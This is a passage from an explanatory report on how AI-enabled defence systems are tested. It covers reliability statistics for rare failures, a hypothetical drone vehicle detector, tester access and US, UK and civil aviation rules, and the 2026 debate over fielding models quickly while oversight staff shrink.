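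Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by a different route. Suppose a system has run for t₀ hours without failure, and the assessor had no useful prior information about it. The chance that it will run for another t hours without failure is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is only 50%. To claim much more, the assessor must have had strong reasons for confidence before the test. A supplier's good record with earlier products is a weak reason. If its last ten products all met their targets, the same kind of reasoning gives an 11/12 (92%) chance that the next one will, provided it is really similar to them.

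Backup systems help less than they seem to, because separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. For example, two detectors trained on the same pictures would probably have the same problem in snow. Opacity also removes one possible reason to be highly confident in a system before testing it.

The objection is correct for failure rates like one in a billion, but it applies less to most of the hypothetical detector's problems. A 12% failure rate in towns at night shows up clearly in 217 trials. Ashmore argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. People often cite Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 article for a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, but the two wrote in 2011 that they had never proposed one. The limit depends on the system and the evidence people can collect about it.

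### Bounds, cautious priors and limited exposure

When testers see no failures, they can use an upper bound on the failure rate instead of an estimate. If all 217 passes over towns at night succeeded, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.4% at 95% confidence, so the risk calculation should use 1.4% rather than zero.

Bounds should also allow for the possibility that the safety argument itself is wrong. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025), the example is a new airliner. Suppose that 90% of properly certified models have an accident rate of no more than one in ten million flights, but 10% are much worse, at one in 100. A passenger on a newly certified model then accepts a risk of up to

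(0.9 × 10⁻⁷) + (0.1 × 10⁻²) ≈ 10⁻³,

or one in 1,000. Almost all of it comes from the doubt about the claim. Making the claim ten times stronger would barely change the total, but a backup claim would. If engineers could show that even the bad models have an accident rate of no more than one in 10,000, the total would fall to about one in 100,000. For the detector, it may therefore be better to spend money on a fallback that works when the model fails than on more trials of the model.

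Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor use prior knowledge without specifying a full prior distribution over possible failure rates, which ordinary Bayesian inference requires. As *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) explains, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculates the worst result that any prior consistent with those beliefs could give.

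Suppose earlier evidence makes an assessor 80% confident that a safeguard fails on no more than one demand in 10,000, and the buyer needs a rate below one in 1,000. The worst consistent prior puts the 80% at exactly one in 10,000 and the other 20% just above one in 1,000. After n demands without failure, the guaranteed confidence is

0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.999ⁿ).

It reaches 95% after 1,731 demands, whereas the zero-failure formula requires 2,995. The reduction is worthwhile, but it depends entirely on the 80%, which someone has to justify.

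A single failure reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no number of later successes can restore it. The assessor's belief allows for a safeguard that never fails, and after a failure the worst prior consistent with that belief puts the whole 80% on this possibility, which the failure has ruled out. The assessor can avoid this only with evidence that the failure rate is not zero, for example that no similar system has ever been perfect.

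*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that poor records can make such methods too optimistic. It compares assessors who know only that a driving monitor failed once with others who know whether the failure was a false alarm or a miss. In one calculation, the assessor who knew the type of failure needed about 1,000 times as many further successes to regain 95% confidence, and with a weaker prior, no number of successes was enough. The failure rates in these examples are far lower than the detector's, but the detector's logs should also record what kind of failure occurred.

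Salako and Muhammad also considered an assessor who doubts that successive results are independent. If the assessor allowed for dependence, confidence at first grew with the number of successes but eventually declined towards zero. A very long run without failure can mean that the system has met only easy conditions. For example, a drone that flies all summer without failure provides little evidence about how it will perform in winter.

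Evidence from one area can still be useful in another. In a numerical example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), an autonomous vehicle moves to an area with fewer adverse conditions. After 200 failure-free scenarios there, conservative confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old area raises it to only about 89.9%, and further old evidence would add little.

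Restricting use reduces risk without requiring proof that a failure is rare. At the failure rates from the 600 trials, ending snow flights would remove 9.0 of the 16.4 units of expected harm. Engineers can also design the wider system so that it doesn't depend on near-perfect software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to provide separate safety mechanisms.

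Staged fielding limits how much harm a system can do before people learn more about it. The operators might begin with a few drones in daylight over desert, and add night flights and towns only after a period without serious failures. Littlewood and Strigini accept that some systems might start with less stringent requirements, but they regard this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which technical evidence alone cannot settle.

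By their 1993 formula, operators who want a 95% chance of completing the next stage without a failure, and have no evidence except past operation, can make that stage only 1/19 as long as all the operation so far. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the next stage would last 53 hours. Doubling the total would take about 14 stages, and the chance of a failure during them would be about 50%, the same as if the operators had flown the second 1,000 hours in a single stage. Stages help because the operators can stop after the first failure, while only a few drones are flying and before they have sent any over a town at night.

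## Who tests, with what access and how much time

Operators can halt a staged fielding after the first failure only if someone notices it and has the authority to act. The other methods also depend on conditions that testers rarely control, such as what the contract lets them examine, how many skilled people they have and when the decision is due.

The table shows what each kind of access allows.

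| What testers can reach | What they can do with it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and labels | Measure coverage; find wrong labels and leakage | How well the model learned from the data |
| The model's parameters | Make saliency maps; rerun failures on other hardware | Which training examples caused a fault, without the data |
| The model's answers, but not its parameters | Score thousands of saved images; run metamorphic tests and LIME | How the model reaches its answers |
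| Only the complete system | Measure how often it fails in realistic use | Whether the model, the camera or the operator caused a failure |

### When a supplier allows only whole-system tests

Suppose a supplier sells the invented detector as a sealed unit. Testers can fly the drone and read the reports on the operator's screen, but they cannot feed the model their own images. The 299-trial demonstration still works, but at ten minutes a pass it takes about 50 hours of flying. With direct access to the model, software could run thousands of saved images through it in an afternoon.

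Testers can also run metamorphic tests with real objects. They might park a van on sand, fly over it 20 times, then lay white sheeting under it to imitate snow and repeat the flights. If the detector finds the van 20 times on sand but only 11 times on the sheeting, the background almost certainly matters. Sheeting lacks the glare and texture of snow, so the testers would still need some winter flights. They can also add netting a little at a time to see whether the detector stops reporting half-hidden vehicles.

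Finding the faulty part is harder. If the testers attach their own camera to the drone and people can easily see in its footage a van that the system missed, darkness or haze probably didn't cause the miss. The supplier's camera could still have blurred the picture. A second camera is useful, but a contract that requires the supplier to save the images from its own camera would be better.

An attentive operator can mask a model's errors. Suppose the model misses 4% of vehicles and an operator watching the video catches three-quarters of those misses. The complete system then misses only 1%. If a busier operator catches only a quarter of them, the system misses 3% with the same model. Testers can detect this masking by recording the model's first report on each pass, before the operator corrects it, and by giving operators a realistic workload.

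A supplier that refuses to release its model may agree to let a trusted third party run it. The buyer gives the third party a set of test images, and the third party returns only the scores, which keeps the images from the supplier. If testers instead send their images to a model on the supplier's servers, the supplier could keep them and train the next version on them, so testers should hold some images back for later versions.

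Whole-system test results don't show what the training data contained. A buyer who has only those results has little basis for claims about conditions the flight tests did not cover, and should approve a narrower range of uses.

### What US defence policy requires

The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) has tried to settle many of these questions before a programme signs a contract. Its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live-fire testing examines how well weapons work and how well systems survive attack.

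Under the manual, programme managers must ensure that test organisations can get the training data, the trained models and the rights to use them. Testers help shape the contract, which may cover the model's parameters, its training settings and the developer's computing environment. The aim is to give testers enough detail to check the developer's performance results.

The manual distinguishes two kinds of test data. Developers and testers share an ordinary test set so that both measure the model the same way. Testers also maintain a second, independent set, which they withhold from the developers. This set must represent operational use, include some unfamiliar examples and allow for faulty inputs. Testers should enlarge it over time. The programme manager and the test organisations together appoint a trusted agent to help maintain the test data.

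Test teams must include people who understand AI, learning models and the related data. Their plans must state when and how often the developer trains the model, including any training during the tests. Programme managers must also set criteria for retesting after fielding. These rules address most of the practical conditions for good testing, but they do not ensure that AI experts are available to join the teams.

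The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. It therefore applies to the invented detector but not to the language model that writes the drone's mission reports.

The manual still appears to be in force, though the evidence is indirect. It implements DoDI 5000.98, a broader instruction on operational testing. The Department of War, in an instruction on testing cyber capabilities issued under its new name, still tells testers to follow DoDI 5000.98. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which has entries up to April 2026, lists no replacement for it.

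A separate framework from the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) divides testing into four parts: the AI model alone, its integration with the rest of the system, how people work with it, and how the complete system performs in operational use. For the invented detector, the first part would measure recall on saved images. The second might show that compressing the model to fit the drone's chip had made it worse at finding buses. The third would test whether operators notice the detector's reports, and the fourth would test the complete system on realistic missions. A supplier that allows only whole-system tests rules out the first part and much of the second.

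Official guidance covers the approval of data and models in less detail. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook leaves fuller treatment of their verification, validation and accreditation to later editions, as the department's policies and standards develop. It also defers generative AI and fuller discussion of reinforcement learning. The responsible office is the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, and an archived copy of its *Developmental Test and Evaluation* web page from April 2026 had no new announcements.

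Leadership and staffing were already concerns in 2023, when the National Academies committee recommended that the Air Force appoint a senior officer or civilian with AI expertise to lead its AI testing, and give that person adequate money and authority. The 2024 manual made many good practices mandatory. Access remains a problem in at least some programmes. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post about a federal audit, an Air Force respondent said that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics.

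### New models within 30 days

The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January puts speed first. It directs CDAO to arrange with suppliers to have the latest AI models ready to deploy within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying future models. It lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the possible blockers to rapid fielding, along with contracting, hiring and data sharing. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements not set by statute.

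The board cannot waive testing that Congress has required. But many details in the 2024 manual, such as data cards and the growth of the independent test set, appear to be departmental policy, so the board could presumably waive them for a particular programme. The strategy sets no standard of evidence for granting a waiver.

Thirty days is enough for some kinds of testing. If testers have already prepared 200 recorded missions for the invented report writer, they can run each one five times in a day or so and compare the results with the previous model's. Thirty days is too short to collect a winter's worth of new footage, or to learn whether operators come to rely on the reports too much after months of use. Teams that prepared their test suites before the model came out can therefore do more testing before the deadline.

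The number of suppliers also affects the testing workload. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that on 1 May the department went from one authorised supplier of frontier models on its most highly classified networks to eight. If each supplier released four new models a year, one would arrive about every 11 days, and if each evaluation took 30 days, testers would have two or three under way at any time.

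On 5 June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which calls for both faster adoption and rigorous testing. The published text gives agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures so they can take on advanced models quickly, but it sets no deadline for deploying new models. Kane and Chaudhry write that the memorandum requires deployment within a month, but that 30-day target comes from the January strategy.

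One provision would help testers directly by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can materially change an AI system on which missions depend without the government's knowledge and approval. This addresses the problem of a supplier silently replacing a remotely run model. But the approval will mean little unless someone first compares the new version with the old one.

The memorandum also asked the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI within 120 days, or by 3 October. Officials will publish the methods only where appropriate, after the White House reviews them, so outsiders may not be able to read them. A planned roadmap for computing resources should include an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

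### Fewer people to check the work

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees operational testing, entered 2026 with far fewer people. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its authorised civilian posts cut from 126 to 30 and ended contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). His memo projected annual savings of $300 million.

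The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had taken on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. DOT&E's acting director gives a more positive account in the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), writing that the office continued to ensure adequate testing and provide independent evaluations.

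Both accounts can be true if the office did good work on the programmes it examined but examined too few. As of February 2026, its oversight list included 15 of about 110 active efforts on one rapid acquisition route, according to Military Times. Some of the others may be too small to need its attention, but the office's staff warned that the armed services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests.

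Replacing the lost expertise could take years. Former acquisition chief William LaPlante says in *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (Air & Space Forces Magazine) that people who know how to test complex weapons are not available "off the street". The department offers an online course on planning tests of AI-enabled systems (Defense Acquisition Magazine, 2026), but it is only an introduction.

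GAO's October 2026 audit, *Artificial Intelligence*, covers a different office, CDAO's Responsible AI Division, which is meant to speed up adoption by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. CDAO officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. In April, 29 of the 64 lines of work in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still unfinished. A council that coordinates this work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

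GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Seven respondents said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Four said their offices had not identified operational risks. GAO warns that ten projects cannot represent the department, which had reported 378 AI uses by February. The survey ended in August 2025, five months before the new strategy, so it shows earlier weaknesses but cannot measure the effect of the department's decision to move faster.

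The department accepted GAO's two recommendations, which were to give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. Both were still open in late October.

### Britain, civil aviation and a common standard

British defence has similar principles but places more weight on safety regulators. The Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936, from November 2024, sets rules for dependable AI throughout a system's life and requires defence organisations to name senior officers responsible for it. Civil aviation gives its regulator the strongest right of access of the three, because a manufacturer cannot sell a new type of airliner for normal service until the regulator has certified it.

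| | US defence | UK defence | US civil aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Programme managers must arrange it, largely through contracts | Buyers likewise depend largely on contracts | Applicants must allow the regulator to make the inspections and tests it needs |
| Independence | Separate test agencies, with DOT&E overseeing selected programmes | The Defence Safety Authority is separate from the teams that buy and operate equipment | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides, but delegates some work to manufacturers' staff |
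| Changes | Each programme sets criteria for new tests | The Military Aviation Authority approves major design changes to certified military aircraft | The FAA approves major design changes; minor ones follow a simpler route |

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates models that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service. For a fixed model, the FAA can treat each new version as a design change, much as the FDA does with medical devices. That approach does not suit a model that changes between flights. European guidance from the same year did not cover learning in service.

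A regulator with legal access to a system may still not understand it. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control function repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing had made the function more powerful during development, and official reviews later found that key FAA staff did not know the full extent of the change. The function did not use machine learning, but the same thing could happen with a retrained model if the developer decides which changes are important enough to report.

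A common standard would make it easier for buyers to ask every supplier for the same evidence. In July 2025, NIST published an outline for a "zero draft" of a standard on AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST intends to develop the draft with public comments and then hand it to private standards bodies, which would put it through their usual consensus process. The outline is still far from a finished standard with requirements that a contract can cite, and NIST's standards for industry are generally voluntary.

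### Whether waiting is the greater risk

Advocates of speed argue that a tool still in testing helps nobody. The January strategy states that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth called barriers, including test and evaluation, "operational risks" in a speech, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The strategy proposes learning from continuous field experiments, with operator feedback within days.

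Their best argument is that real use automatically has the right mix of conditions, or operational profile. Field experience also reveals unplanned uses. Speed can matter in war too. Kane and Chaudhry cite a report that US Central Command used Claude, within the Maven targeting system, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of a campaign against Iran. That figure is evidence of pace, but not of how many targets were correct or how a slower process would have performed.

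Operational use produces good evidence only if someone finds and records the failures, including missed vehicles that operators never hear about. The model must also stay in use long enough to be tested. If the report writer handles ten missions a day, operators need 30 days to complete the 299 faultless missions that support a claim of 99% reliability, and a supplier that replaces the model every month would restart the count each time.

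Kane and Chaudhry call the removal of many barriers necessary and long overdue, but they criticize the department for not putting in place the staff, facilities and policies to evaluate what it adopts. They argue that a hurried evaluation can leave a model's failure modes unidentified, and that operators who discover those failures themselves will stop trusting the model and work around it.

The evidence for that last step is limited. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions, but it dates from April 2025 and the models tested have long since been replaced. They also report that the department missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects. The missed deadline undermines the claim that the strategy quickly produced working systems, but it is not a result of too little testing. GAO's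 findings on staff are stronger evidence that oversight is thin, but they do not show that thin oversight has caused failures in the field.

Neither side has published a comparison of systems that skipped tests with similar systems that did not. A simple calculation shows what one would need to measure. Suppose that every 100 road trips cause 30 units of harm without the invented drone, and the 16.4 units estimated from the 600 trials with it. If crews make 100 trips a month, each month of delay adds 13.6 units of harm. Now suppose that a month of extra testing leads to a repair that reduces the harm to 12 units per 100 trips. The repair then prevents 4.4 units a month, which offsets the harm from the delay after about three months of use.

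On those figures, waiting is worthwhile for a detector that will fly for years, but not for a model that the supplier will replace next month, unless the repair or the new test cases carry over to its successor. Staged fielding would also recover much of what is lost by waiting, because the drones could work in easier conditions while tests continue in harder ones.

The calculation assumes that an imperfect drone is safer than no drone. If crews drive faster because the screen shows a clear road, the harm could rise above 30 units, and early fielding would make things worse from the first day. To rule this out, testers would have to watch real crews use the drone's reports as well as test the model. Trials of that kind take the most staff and are the hardest to fit into 30 days.
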